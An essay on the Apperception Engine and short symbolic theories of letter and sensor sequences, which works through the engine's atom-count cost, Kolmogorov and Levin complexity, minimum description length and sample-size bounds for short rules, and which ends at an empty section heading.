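# Readable theories of symbolic sequences: short explanations, predictive accuracy and the cost of search

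## Sequences, theories and the case for readable explanations

Symbolic sequence induction is the task of finding rules that regenerate an observed sequence of discrete symbols, so that missing or future symbols follow from the rules. Researchers have tested programs of this kind on the following sequence:

b, a, b, b, b, b, b, c, b, b, d, b, b, e, b, ...

The sequence has a one-line explanation. The letters come in groups of three, each of the form (b, x, b), and x moves one letter up the alphabet from group to group: bab, bbb, bcb, bdb, beb. The pattern is hard to see because x is b in the second group, which puts five b's in a row and obscures where the groups begin. Anyone who sees the pattern can predict that the next group is bfb.

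The sequence comes from Seek Whence, a collection of puzzles by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called this one the project's "theme song" because of its difficulty. In *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020) converted Hofstadter's number sequences to letters and added sequences from the C-test, an intelligence test Hernández-Orallo had designed in the 1990s, to make a set of thirty sequences.

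An obvious objection to such puzzles is that a finite sequence can continue in any way. Take a, b, b, c, c. Someone who reads it as one a, two b's and the start of three c's expects another c, while someone who reads it as the pairs ab, bc, cd expects a d. Hernández-Orallo responded by admitting only sequences that he called unquestionable. A sequence is unquestionable if, in a fixed programming language, no program that continues it differently is nearly as short as the shortest program that generates it. The C-test sequences meet this standard by construction, and Evans and colleagues observed that Hofstadter's also meet it in the language of their own system. This standard makes the puzzles fairer, but it also means that the right answer to a C-test item is by definition the continuation given by the shortest program. A system that looks for short theories therefore starts with an advantage,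 and a high score on these items is rather weak evidence that short theories predict well elsewhere.

Explanations are also useful for more than prediction. In *Making sense of sensory input*, Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2019) work through a record of two sensors, a and b, each of which is on or off at each of ten time steps. Some readings are missing: both sensors at steps 1 and 10, a at step 5, and b at step 9. One theory that fits the remaining readings has both sensors repeating the cycle on, on, off, with a one step ahead of b. This theory implies that both sensors are on at step 10 (prediction), that both were on at step 1 (retrodiction, the recovery of earlier values), and that a was off at step 5 and b off at step 9 (imputation, the filling of gaps). It can do all three because it specifies the state of both sensors at every step. Evans and colleagues regard the ability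 to predict as a by-product of having made sense of the sequence.

### The Apperception Engine

The program that solved these tasks is the Apperception Engine. Richard Evans, of the AI laboratory DeepMind and Imperial College London, developed it with Hernández-Orallo, Johannes Welbl, Pushmeet Kohli and Marek Sergot, and they first described it in 2019. "Apperception" is a term from Leibniz and Kant that the team uses to mean fitting what one perceives into a coherent whole. In his 2020 doctoral thesis, *Kant's cognitive architecture*, Evans says that the first half of the *Critique of Pure Reason* inspired the conditions the engine imposes on its theories.

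The engine takes in a sequence of time steps, each of them a set of atoms. An atom is the smallest statement in the engine's logic, such as "sensor a is on". Some readings may be missing, but the rest must already be discrete symbols. (A later version, which *Apperception* describes, puts a neural network in front of the engine to turn noisy pixel images into symbols. The rules remain readable in that version, but the network's weights are not.) The user also supplies a list of the kinds of thing involved and some constraints on which readings exclude each other. If no constraint prevents a light from being on and off at once, a theory in which it is always both will agree with every possible reading.

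The output is a theory written in an extension of the logic language Datalog. When the engine runs the theory, it produces a trace, which is the full sequence of states, including any hidden facts the theory posits. The theory explains the observed sequence if every reading appears in the trace at the right step.

### What a theory contains

Evans and colleagues print the first theory that the engine found for the theme song. Its type signature, which lists the kinds, objects, properties and relations, includes one sensor, the letters and three cells (c1, c2 and c3). The cells don't appear in any reading. The engine posits them to explain the readings, much as a person might posit a mechanism behind a display.

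The starting facts put b in c1, b in c2 and a in c3. They arrange the cells in a ring, place the sensor on c1, and mark c3 as a different sort of cell from the other two. Three rules then generate everything else:

- The sensor shows the letter of the cell it is on.
- At the next step, the sensor is on the next cell in the ring.
- If the sensor is on a cell of c3's sort, then at the next step that cell holds the next letter of the alphabet.

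The rule about what the sensor shows is a static rule, which connects facts that hold at the same moment. The other two are causal rules, which connect the facts of one moment to the facts of the next. Finally there are constraints: the sensor shows exactly one letter, each cell holds exactly one letter, and each cell has exactly one successor in the ring. Running the theory by hand for nine steps gives this:

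| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor is on | c1 | c3 | c2 | c1 | c3 | c2 | c1 | c3 | c2 |
| Letter in c3 | a | a | b | b | b | c | c | c | d |
| Sensor shows | b | a | b | b | b | b | b | c | b |

The bottom row is the theme song. The run of five b's is a coincidence that occurs at step 5, when the climbing letter reaches b.

The letter b stays in c1 and c2 without a rule because of the frame axiom, a general principle of the language by which a fact stays true at the next step unless a new fact contradicts it. This keeps theories small, since the rules need to cover only what changes. The constraints determine what counts as a contradiction. When c3 acquires b, the constraint of one letter per cell removes the a; without it, c3 would keep collecting letters. The language also favours general rules, because rules may contain variables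 but not names of individual objects. The engine could not write "c3 climbs", so it had to give c3 a property and write a rule for anything with that property.

Evans and colleagues hold that a theory can explain a sequence without making sense of it, so they add four unity conditions. Spatial unity requires a chain of relations between any two objects at every step, though the relations need not be spatial in the ordinary sense. Conceptual unity requires every property and relation to appear in some constraint, such as one that prevents an object from being both "on" and "off". Static unity requires the facts at each moment to satisfy all the constraints and static rules. Temporal unity requires causal rules to link each state to the next. Every trace meets this condition because, by definition, the causal rules are applied at each step of a trace.

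These conditions still allow useless theories. Every valid input provably has at least one unified theory, but the proof constructs it by brute force. For a light that goes on, off, on, off, on, off, on, the construction introduces seven hidden states, one for each step, with a rule leading from each state to the next and a rule for whether the light is on in each state. The paper calls the result "degenerate and unilluminating". It also predicts badly. No rule leads out of the seventh state, so the frame axiom keeps the light on for ever, whereas anyone looking at the sequence would expect it to go off at step 8. The engine therefore looks for the lowest-cost theory among those that fit the data and pass the unity tests, where cost is the number of atoms in a theory's starting facts and rules.

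### Why the authors want short symbolic theories

One could justify preferring short theories simply as a way to avoid such lookup tables. But other merits are claimed for these theories too, and each claim needs testing.

The most prominent is that symbolic theories are human-readable and hence verifiable. The theme-song theory bears this out on a small scale, with ten starting facts and three rules that a patient reader can execute with a pencil. Verification has a formal side as well. A theory has finitely many objects and properties, hence finitely many possible states, and each state depends only on the one before, so the trace must sooner or later enter a loop. A finite computation can then settle whether a given statement ever comes true. (The 2019 paper states the theorem too strongly, as a return to the first state. One of its own examples has an object that is p at the first step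 and q ever after. An eventual loop is all that the check needs.)

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that machine-written logic programs become harder to read when they grow large and contain many invented properties, but maintain that even a large program is easier to understand than a large array of neural-network weights. They report no test of that comparison on readers. Some of the engine's theories are larger than the one for the theme song. It needed 16 rules with 44 conditions in total for the drum rhythm of a mazurka, and 10 rules and 34 starting facts for the tune *Three Blind Mice*. The engine also gives invented properties names like q1 and q2. Evans and colleagues had to work out for themselves that q1 in the theme-song theory means "object that increases its letter", and some of the readability of the published examples is surely due to their commentary.

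They also claim that the engine needs little data. The inputs in their experiments are under 300 bits, the thirty letter sequences average about 28 bits each, and the engine processes each sequence without training on earlier ones. But the authors attribute the low data requirement to the restrictions of the language and to the unity conditions, so it isn't, as it stands, an argument for shortness. The designers also supply some of the information missing from the data. They give the engine the order of the alphabet in the letter tasks and, in every domain, a graded series of templates, which are outlines that limit which objects and how many rules a theory may use. The authors say that the engine can learn the alphabet's order on a simpler task and reuse it, and that it can run with a general-purpose series of templates, but more slowly.

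The 2019 paper's most direct claim about length is that "shorter interpretations are more human-readable, and transfer better to new situations". The paper attributes the better transfer to shorter theories having fewer atoms in the conditions of their rules, which tends to make them more general. A rule with fewer conditions does apply in more circumstances, but it produces more errors if it is wrong in those circumstances. No experiment in the paper takes a theory learned in one situation and applies it to another.

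A shorter theory may also have more conditions in each rule. For the two sensors, the theory of the on-on-off cycle uses six rules with one condition each. A rival theory adds a third, unseen sensor, arranges the three in a ring, and has each sensor copy its neighbour's previous state. It uses two rules with two conditions each. The rival scores better on the engine's cost measure, with fewer conditions in total but more in each rule. I don't know how to tell from the count which theory would do better on a new pair of sensors.

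 The count alone does not settle it; someone would have to try both.

A theory can also be readable and wrong. The engine correctly continued 23 of the thirty letter sequences. For four it found no theory within its limits of time and memory, and for three it returned a unified theory that predicted the wrong next letter. A reader could not have told from the form of those three theories that they were wrong. Finding a theory that fits also does not rule out a shorter one, so the engine keeps searching until its time runs out, which in these experiments could take four hours on a desktop computer.

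The case for short theories involves three separate questions. The first is whether shorter theories predict better, which can be answered with mathematics and with experiments that remove the preference for shortness and measure the difference. The second is whether people understand shorter theories better, which has to be tested on people because a count of atoms measures only the text. The third, even if the answer to both is yes, is whether it is worth the extra computing to look for the shortest theory after finding one that fits.

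## How the cost of a theory is counted

Evans and colleagues write the Apperception Engine's count of atoms as a formula:

cost = |I| + Σ (n + 1)

Here |I| is the number of starting facts, n is the number of conditions in a rule, the added 1 stands for the rule's conclusion, and the sum runs over all the rules. The rule "if a sensor is on, then at the next step it is off" has one condition and one conclusion, so it costs 2. Static and causal rules with the same number of conditions cost the same. A rule with no conditions always applies and costs 1.

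### Three theories of two sensors

The two-sensor record from *Making sense of sensory input* is short enough to work through in full. These are the readings, with a dash for each missing one:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | – | off | on | on | – | on | on | off | on | – |
| Sensor b | – | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | – | – |

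Evans and colleagues give three theories that fit this record. The state-machine theory treats each sensor as a separate machine with three hidden states, p1, p2 and p3. Three rules move a sensor from p1 to p2, from p2 to p3, and from p3 back to p1. Three more turn the sensor on in p1 and p2 and off in p3. Each of the six rules has one condition and one conclusion, so together they contain 12 atoms. Two starting facts put a in p2 and b in p1, which keeps a one step ahead. Two more relate a to b and b to a. No rule uses this relation, which is included only to satisfy spatial unity. The four starting facts and 12 rule atoms give a cost of 16.

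The ring theory adds an unseen sensor, c, and places the three sensors in a circle, so that b comes after a, c after b, and a after c. If a sensor is on, the sensor after it is on at the next step; if a sensor is off, the sensor after it is off at the next step. Each of these two rules has two conditions, one for the sensor's state and one for its place in the circle, so the rules contain 6 atoms. Six starting facts give the state and the place of each sensor, which brings the cost to 12. Running the theory for four steps gives this:

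| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor a | on | off | on | on |
| Sensor b | on | on | off | on |
| Sensor c (unseen) | off | on | on | off |

Step 4 is the same as step 1, so the three steps repeat. The rows for a and b match every reading in the record.

In the moving-sensor theory, two sensors travel round a ring of three unseen cells, two black and one white. One rule turns a sensor on when it is at a black cell, another turns it off when it is at the white cell, and a third moves it one cell round the ring at each step. Each rule has two conditions and one conclusion, so the three rules contain 9 atoms. There are 8 starting facts, which give the positions of the two sensors, the three links between cells and the three cell colours. Adding these to the 9 atoms in the rules gives a cost of 17.

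The ring theory has the lowest cost of the three, even though it contains an object that nobody observed. A sensor that is on may stay on or go off at the next step, so its current reading doesn't determine its next one. The state-machine theory stores the missing information in three invented properties and needs a rule to translate each into on or off. In the ring theory, the states of the other sensors supply that information. The unseen sensor adds two starting facts, but the rules need only 6 atoms instead of 12. If only objects were counted, the state-machine theory would have the lowest cost.

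The record contains 14 readings, so the state-machine theory and the moving-sensor theory both have more atoms than the readings they explain. (They do also supply the six missing readings and all later ones.)

These three theories make the same predictions. All of them repeat every three steps and give the same readings for a and b at each of those steps, so no later reading from the two sensors could distinguish them. Choosing by cost here means choosing an account of the mechanism, and the only reason to prefer the ring is that it takes less writing.

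Small details of the set-up can also change the ranking. When Evans and colleagues ran the engine on this record, they added an extra object, a grid to which every sensor must belong. The engine first found a compressed state machine with two hidden states, in which a sensor's own reading partly replaces the third. Later it found a version of the ring with an unseen sensor. Both cost 15 by the definition above. The state machine has 5 starting facts and 10 atoms in its rules, and the ring has 8 starting facts and 7 atoms. The ring no longer costs less because three of its starting facts only place the three sensors on the grid, and without them it would cost 12 again.

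### A perfect fit with a bad prediction

Cost matters for prediction when theories fit the same readings but continue them differently. In the earlier example of a light that goes on, off, on, off, on, off, on, the brute-force theory gives every step its own hidden state. It has two starting facts. One puts the light in its first state, and the other attaches it to a "world" object, which the general construction adds so that spatial unity holds for any number of sensors. The theory also has six rules for moving between states and seven for setting the light. Each rule has 2 atoms, so the total cost is 2 + (13 × 2) = 28.

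A much smaller theory has one starting fact, that the light is on, and two rules, that on becomes off and that off becomes on. Each rule has 2 atoms, so the theory costs 5. There is only one object, so spatial unity requires no relation. Both theories fit all seven readings, but at step 8 the brute-force theory predicts that the light stays on, while the two-rule theory predicts that it turns off.

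The difference in cost grows as the record gets longer. Each new reading adds a state to the brute-force theory, with one rule to enter the state and one to set the light, so for T readings of a single light the cost is 4T. The two-rule theory still has a cost of 5 after a thousand readings. Evans and colleagues use the brute-force theory to set an upper bound on the complexity of the theory a sequence needs. For the seven readings, the lowest-cost theory has a cost of at most 28.

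The lowest-cost theory doesn't always predict correctly. Suppose the record stops after two readings, on and off. The lowest-cost theory that fits has one starting fact, that the light is on, and one rule without conditions, which turns it off at every later step. Its cost is 2, and it predicts off at step 3. The alternating theory has a cost of 5 and predicts on. If the light does alternate, the lower-cost theory is wrong, and the third reading rules it out.

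### What the count leaves out

A theory's cost includes its starting facts and rules but not its other two parts, the type signature and the constraints. A theory can therefore introduce new kinds, objects, properties and exclusions without adding to its cost, which rises only when it states facts or rules about them. The theory for Hofstadter's theme song benefits from this because it relies at every turn of the ring on the constraint of one letter per cell, which isn't counted.

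Leaving invented objects, properties and relations out of the count does not change the order of the theories in the two-sensor example. If each one added one unit, the state-machine theory would rise to 20, the ring theory to 14 and the moving-sensor theory to 24.

A theory that is free to choose all its own constraints can have a low cost without describing the sequence. For example, if no constraint prevents a light from being on and off at once, a theory in which an alternating light is always both needs only two starting facts and no rules. Evans and colleagues show that this theory can even satisfy conceptual unity by inventing two properties, p and q, with the constraints that on excludes p and off excludes q. Its cost is 2, compared with 5 for the theory that describes the alternation. Adding one unit for each invented property would raise the 2 only to 4. The user therefore has to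 supply constraints on the observed properties, which a theory may add to but not drop.

They also name two other measures that they could have used. One is the Kolmogorov complexity of the theory, which is the length of the shortest program that generates it. For any object x and a fixed general-purpose computer U, the formula is

K(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x }

where p is a program and ℓ(p) is its length in bits. A program that generates a theory has to write out the whole of it, so this measure would include the type signature and the constraints. It would also give a discount for internal repetition. The brute-force theory of the light has 13 rules that follow an obvious pattern, and a short loop could print them all.

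The other measure is Levin complexity, which adds a penalty for running time:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log τ(p) }

Here τ(p) is the time that program p takes to produce x. With logarithms to base 2, doubling a program's running time adds one bit. Evans and colleagues suggest measuring the time needed to generate a theory's trace until it first repeats. This would hardly separate the three two-sensor theories, which all repeat after three steps, but it would penalise a short theory whose trace takes a very long time to repeat.

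No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, because some shorter program may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop and print x. Levin's penalty removes this difficulty, since a program that has run for too long can no longer give the minimum. The atom count is cruder than either measure, but anyone can work it out by reading the theory.

### Sequences with one cheap continuation

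Some theory always has the lowest cost, so finding it does not show whether the record is long enough to support a prediction. Hernández-Orallo's standard of unquestionability therefore also considers programs nearly as short as the shortest. The cutoff for "nearly as short" is a matter of choice. After the readings "on" and "off", the two theories of the light differ by 3 atoms, so the record is questionable if 3 atoms counts as a small difference.

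The standard questionable case is a, b, b, c, c, which can continue with c or d. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which presents a new version of the C-test, also rejects it, but reaches d by a different rule: one a, then two of each later letter. That rule and the pairs ab, bc, cd generate the same endless sequence, so neither makes the other questionable. The same is true of the three theories of the two sensors. A theory becomes questionable only when a simple rival continues the sequence differently, as the rule that leads to another c does here.

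One more letter is enough to tell the two continuations apart. Evans and colleagues included longer versions of both among their thirty sequences: a, b, b, c, c, c, d, d, d, d, e and a, b, b, c, c, d, d, e, e.

Hernández-Orallo produced the C-test items by machine. He enumerated programs in a small special-purpose language, ran each one to generate letters, and kept the sequences that were unquestionable. He graded the items' difficulty by Levin's measure, which counts program length with some allowance for running time, because, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains, a practical test needs a computable measure of complexity. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) reports preliminary results in which people's performance correlated with this difficulty and with their IQ test results. Levin's measure therefore has at least a rough relation to how hard people find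 it to discover a pattern. These results don't show how hard people find it to follow a rule that someone else has written down.

Hofstadter's sequences were not generated by a program, so Evans and colleagues checked them by examining the sizes of the smallest theories in the engine's language. The three items for which the engine predicted the wrong letter may be counterexamples to the idea that the smallest theory gives the expected answer. Either the engine missed a smaller theory that gave the expected continuation, or the smallest theory in that language gave a different one. The engine's score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

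### The costs of the engine's solutions

Evans and colleagues list the costs of the theories the engine found for six of the letter sequences. The last column below shows each cost recalculated from the definition.

| Sequence | Starting facts | Rules | Conditions | Listed cost | Cost by the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | 7 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| f, a, f, b, f, c, f, d, f | 7 | 3 | 6 | 18 | 16 |
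| b, a, b, b, b, ... (theme song) | 14 | 3 | 6 | 25 | 23 |
| a, a, b, a, b, c, a, b, c, d, a, b, c, d, e | 7 | 8 | 19 | 39 | 34 |
| a, b, c, c, d, d, e, e, e, f, f, f | 8 | 8 | 21 | 42 | 37 |
| b, a, a, b, b, b, a, a, a, a, b, b, b, b, b | 7 | 8 | 23 | 43 | 38 |

The listed figures are one higher per causal rule than the definition gives. The six rank in the same order either way, so the discrepancy matters only when comparing these figures with costs worked out by hand.

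The theory that Evans and colleagues print for the theme song has ten starting facts and three rules of 3, 3 and 5 atoms, so it costs 21 by the definition, but the theory in the table costs 23. The same thing happens with rule 110, a cellular automaton in which cells form a ring and each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. The printed theory for rule 110 has two rules and costs 32, while the listed theory has four rules and costs 36. The table therefore lists the costs of theories that the engine returned, and in at least these two cases a theory with a lower cost was available.

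The automata also show why costs from different domains are hard to compare. Evans and colleagues used eleven cells, and every theory needs 22 starting facts, one for each cell's state and one for its neighbour. In rule 0, every cell is off after the first step, whatever its neighbours do. One rule without conditions covers this, so the theory costs 23, the same as the listed theory of the theme song. Nearly all of the cost for rule 0 comes from the starting facts, so a larger ring would cost more even though the law would be just as simple. A fact about one cell adds as much to the count as a condition in a universal law.

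The cost of a theory also doesn't match how difficult people find the sequence. The theme song is difficult, but its theory has a much lower cost than the theory for a, a, b, a, b, c, a, b, c, d, which many people would probably work out sooner. Its misleading run of five b's adds nothing to the cost. The three sequences with the highest costs in the table all contain groups that grow longer. In the letter tasks the engine has no numbers to count with, so a theory needs many conditions to track the length of the current group with invented objects and properties. All three theories would be much shorter in a language with a command to repeat something n times.

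## Minimum description length and what it guarantees about prediction

The Apperception Engine's atom count ranks theories that fit every reading. It can't compare a short theory that gets one reading wrong with a long theory that gets them all right, and real sensors do make mistakes. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, handles this by measuring theories and errors in the same unit, the bit. It selects the theory with the smallest total of

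L(theory) + L(data given theory)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the theory, and the second is the number needed to write down the data for a reader who already has the theory. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains, minimising this sum automatically trades the complexity of a theory against its fit to the data.

Suppose someone wants to send a record of a thousand readings from a light that is either on or off. Sending the readings one by one takes 1,000 bits. If the light alternates, the sender can transmit the rule and the starting state instead, which might take a few dozen bits. If three readings break the pattern, the sender adds their positions, at about 10 bits each, and the receiver can still reconstruct the record exactly. A more complex theory that also explained the three exceptions would shorten the message only if it added fewer than about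 30 bits to the rule.

### From probabilities to bits

The two-part sum follows from Bayes' rule. For a theory T and data D, the rule is

p(T | D) = p(T) × p(D | T) / p(D)

The denominator is the same for every theory, so the most probable theory is the one that maximises p(T) × p(D | T). Taking the negative logarithm to base 2 turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum. The most probable theory is therefore the one that minimises

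−log₂ p(T) − log₂ p(D | T)

If the prior probability p(T) is 2^(−L(T)), where L(T) is the theory's length in bits, the first term is L(T). The second term is the length of the data in the code that is optimal under T's probabilities, where an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. Each extra bit in a theory halves its prior, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts out about a thousand times less probable. The two become equally probable only if the longer theory makes the data about a thousand times more probable than its rival does.

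Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2025), in *Bayesian symbolic regression*, apply this reasoning to programs that search for a formula to fit numerical data. They see the common unit as the main advantage, because nobody has to choose by hand how much complexity a given improvement in fit justifies. They also point out that leaving out the prior favors long formulas, because it treats all formulas as equally probable and there are exponentially more long ones than short ones.

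These lengths have to come from a code that a receiver can decode. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another. Four theories could have the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111, for example. A receiver who gets 110010 can split it into 110, 0 and 10 without any separators. Codewords of lengths L₁, L₂ and so on can form a prefix code exactly when they satisfy the Kraft condition:

2^(−L₁) + 2^(−L₂) + ... ≤ 1

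The four codewords above give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, which leaves no room for a fifth. The definition of a description length L in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the same condition, that the values 2^(−L) add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities.

It also limits the number of short descriptions. Every theory with a description of k bits or fewer adds at least 2^(−k) to the sum, and the sum cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 2^k such theories. For example, in any language, at most 1,024 theories have descriptions of 10 bits or fewer.

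The engine's atom count does not satisfy the Kraft condition. With two sensors that can each be on or off, four different theories consist of a single starting fact. Each contains one atom and would contribute 1/2 to the Kraft sum, so these four alone add up to 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. An atom takes more than one bit to write down because it has to be picked out from all the atoms available, which takes 3 bits if there are eight and more if there are more. The atom count is at best roughly proportional to a length in bits, and the number of bits per atom varies from one domain to another.

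### Solomonoff, Wallace and Rissanen

Three lines of work led to this criterion. Ray Solomonoff proposed a theory of inductive inference in 1964 in which the probability of a sequence depends on the programs that generate it. Chris Wallace and David Boulton introduced the minimum message length (MML) principle in 1968, and Jorma Rissanen introduced MDL in 1978. Accounts differ on how much Wallace influenced Rissanen. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) lists both Solomonoff's theory and MML as inspirations for MDL, while *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) describes Rissanen's work as independent.

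MML and MDL both choose the shortest encoding but use different codes. MML is explicitly Bayesian, and *An Axiomatisation of Error Intolerant Estimation* (2024) uses the name for a family of Bayesian methods. According to *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, an MML message always has two parts, and its designers aim for the shortest message on average, given a prior that expresses their own beliefs. Rissanen's approach, MDL, avoids such beliefs and uses codes designed to keep small the largest number of bits by which the encoding can exceed the best available description of the data.

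Besides two-part messages, MDL includes a variant called prequential coding, which Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) use in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. The sender and receiver start with identical copies of a model, use its current prediction to encode and decode each item, and then update both copies in the same way. The total length measures how well the model learns, but the message never includes a description of the model, so someone who wants a theory to read needs the two-part form.

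MDL and MML often lead to similar choices. However, Grünwald (2013), in *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling*, found that MDL gave more accurate predictions than the MML estimators on small data sets. He compared statistical models, not logical theories, so the result may not carry over to systems such as the engine. The engine's noisy version uses a two-part code with a fixed prior. This fits under either name, but it is called MDL in most of the literature on sequence prediction.

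### The price of an exception

Evans and colleagues introduce their noise-tolerant cost with a sensor that reads q at step 3 and p at the other 19 of 20 steps. The original engine has to account for the stray q, so it invents three properties that act as a counter and switch the sensor to q at step 3. The resulting theory has two starting facts and four rules of 2 atoms each, for a cost of 10. A later stray reading would require a longer counter.

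The tolerant version allows mismatches and charges for them:

cost = len(θ) + β × Σ |Sᵢ − τᵢ|

Here θ is the theory, len(θ) is its length, Sᵢ is the set of readings at step i, and τᵢ is the state that the theory's trace gives for that step. The difference between Sᵢ and τᵢ counts the readings that the trace fails to reproduce. Missing readings add nothing to the total. The theory that the sensor always reads p has one starting fact and one mismatch, so its total is 1 + β, or 2 when β is 1. The theory with the counter has a lower total only when β is above 9.

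Evans and colleagues derive the formula from Bayes' rule as described above. They give each theory a prior of 2 to the power of minus its length. They assume that the readings at each step depend only on the trace at that step, so the probability of the whole record is a product over steps. They set the probability of each step's readings to 2 to the power of minus the number of mismatches at that step. Taking logarithms gives the length plus the total number of mismatches. They add β only in the final formula and do not derive it.

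A simple model of noise can supply one. Suppose that each reading has two possible values and is wrong with probability e, independently of the others. If a theory predicts n readings and gets m of them wrong, the probability of the record is e^m × (1 − e)^(n − m). In bits, this is

n × log₂(1/(1 − e)) + m × log₂((1 − e)/e)

The first part is the same for every theory that predicts all n readings, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. The second part charges a fixed amount for each mismatch, and that amount is β:

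| Share of readings that are wrong | β, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |

β sets how much extra length the criterion accepts for a better fit, and its right value depends on how reliable the sensors are. If half the readings are wrong, β is zero, because the readings are then no more informative than coin flips. As the error rate approaches zero, β grows without limit and the tolerant version becomes the original one. These values assume that the theory's length is measured in bits. If length is counted in atoms instead, and each atom takes 4 bits to write down, a β of 1 adds a 4-bit penalty for each mismatch, which suits sensors that are wrong about once in 17 readings. A user who sets β without estimating the error rate is balancing fit and complexity by hand, which Guimerà and Sales-Pardo wanted to avoid.

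### Ten steps and thirty steps

Evans and colleagues illustrate the new cost with their record of two sensors, which has 14 readings over ten steps. The empty theory has no starting facts and no rules, so its trace is empty, all 14 readings are mismatches, and its cost is 14 when β is 1. They report that this theory has the lowest cost for the ten-step record, but that a theory with three hidden states has the lowest cost when the record is 30 steps long.

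The printed three-state theory fits all 14 readings. Its three starting facts and five rules of 2 atoms each give it a description length of 13, which would be shorter than the empty theory's even at ten steps. But it doesn't relate the two sensors to each other, as spatial unity requires. Adding two starting facts, relating a to b and b to a, raises its description length to 15, which is 1 more than the empty theory's.

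By the formula, though, a theory in which both sensors are always on has a shorter total description than the empty theory. It needs two starting facts for the sensors and two to connect them, and it gets only the 4 "off" readings out of 14 wrong, so its total description length is 4 + 4 = 8. The ring theory with the unseen third sensor, which fits everything, has a total of 12. The empty theory also violates a constraint of the task, since every sensor has to be either on or off and its trace leaves both undetermined. The example still illustrates the point about short records if the always-on theory replaces the empty one.

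To see what happens over 30 steps, suppose that the sensors continue in the same cycle and that the same gaps recur every ten steps. The record then has 42 readings, of which 14 are "off". With β at 1, the costs are:

| Theory | Length | Mismatches in 10 steps | Cost for 10 steps | Mismatches in 30 steps | Cost for 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 14 | 14 | 42 | 42 |
| Both sensors always on | 4 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 18 |
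| Three states, sensors connected | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Ring with an unseen sensor | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A theory's length is counted only once, but a theory that misses the pattern accumulates mismatches as the record grows, and each one adds to the total description length. At ten steps, the always-on theory has 4 mismatches, which add less than the extra atoms in either theory that captures the cycle. At 30 steps it has 14, and both of those theories give a shorter total description.

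Raising β has a similar effect to lengthening the record. For the ten-step record, the ring has the lowest total of the four candidates when β is above 2. At a lower β, the criterion treats the four "off" readings as noise, although the record contains none. Tolerating errors therefore requires more data. Evans and colleagues confirmed this in tests, where the tolerant version needed longer sequences than the original to find the same patterns.

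### A weight or a limit

One can also set a limit on errors, rather than adding the length of their corrections to the length of the theory, and look for the shortest theory within that limit. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) does this for explanations of neural networks. It starts from the two-part sum of an explanation's complexity and the information needed to correct it. Because the network is fully known, no discrepancy between it and the explanation can be attributed to noisy data. The paper therefore minimizes complexity alone, among explanations that stay within a tolerance set by the user.

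The original engine also uses a limit, set to zero mismatches. Users can choose a limit if they know how much error is acceptable, or a weight if they know how often the sensors fail.

The two forms don't always yield the same theories. Suppose the ten-step record had another theory, of length 10 with 2 mismatches. With a limit of 2 mismatches, it would be the shortest theory allowed. But its total would be lower than the always-on theory's only if β were above 3, and lower than the ring's only if β were below 1, so no value of β would select it. A user who only varies the weight can miss such a compromise.

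### How many examples a short rule needs

The best-known guarantee for short rules concerns the number of examples. Yang and colleagues give a version with a complete proof. A learner sees n cases, each with the right answer, and chooses the shortest rule that gets all of them right. If the true rule has a description of k bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule's error rate on new cases is at most

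(k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

To reach an error rate of ε, the learner therefore needs on the order of k/ε cases. For a 5 per cent error rate with 95 per cent confidence, it needs about 340 cases for a 20-bit rule and about 1,450 for a 100-bit rule.

The proof relies on there being few short descriptions. A rule that is wrong on a share p of cases fits n independent cases by luck with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). One bad rule is therefore unlikely to fit many cases, but a learner who considers enough bad rules will probably find one that does. To account for this, the proof sets a lower error threshold for shorter rules. A rule of length L counts as bad if its error rate is above (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, and the probability that such a rule fits every case is then at most δ × 2^(−L). By the Kraft condition, these probabilities add up to at most δ over all rules. The true rule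 fits all the cases, so the shortest rule that fits is no longer than k bits.

The guarantee covers every rule that fits all the cases, but the bound is weaker for longer rules. A long rule that fits may still predict perfectly, though the theorem gives less reason to trust it.

The theorem assumes that the true rule can be described in the language, that the answers contain no noise, and that the training and test cases are drawn independently from the same source. Successive symbols of one sequence are not independent draws, so the theorem suits a program that learns one rule from many separate examples better than it suits the engine, which continues a single short sequence.

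Even if the theorem applied, its bound would not explain the engine's success on such sequences. The theory that Evans and colleagues give for Hofstadter's theme song is 21 atoms long. With 15 letters, 95 per cent confidence and an unrealistically low one bit per atom, the formula gives an upper limit of 117 per cent on the error rate, which rules nothing out.

Yang and colleagues mainly study what happens when the test cases come from a different source than the training examples. Their language models learn from written-out calculations in which the working for every subproblem stays visible. In the training examples, the answer to an inner subproblem may happen to equal the final answer. A rule that copies the inner answer then fits as well as a rule that does the calculation, and it is shorter, so a preference for short rules selects the wrong one. The guarantee still holds for further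 examples of the same kind. But on calculations only modestly longer than those in training, the models' accuracy collapsed, while models that saw only the current subproblem stayed accurate.

### Predicting one symbol at a time

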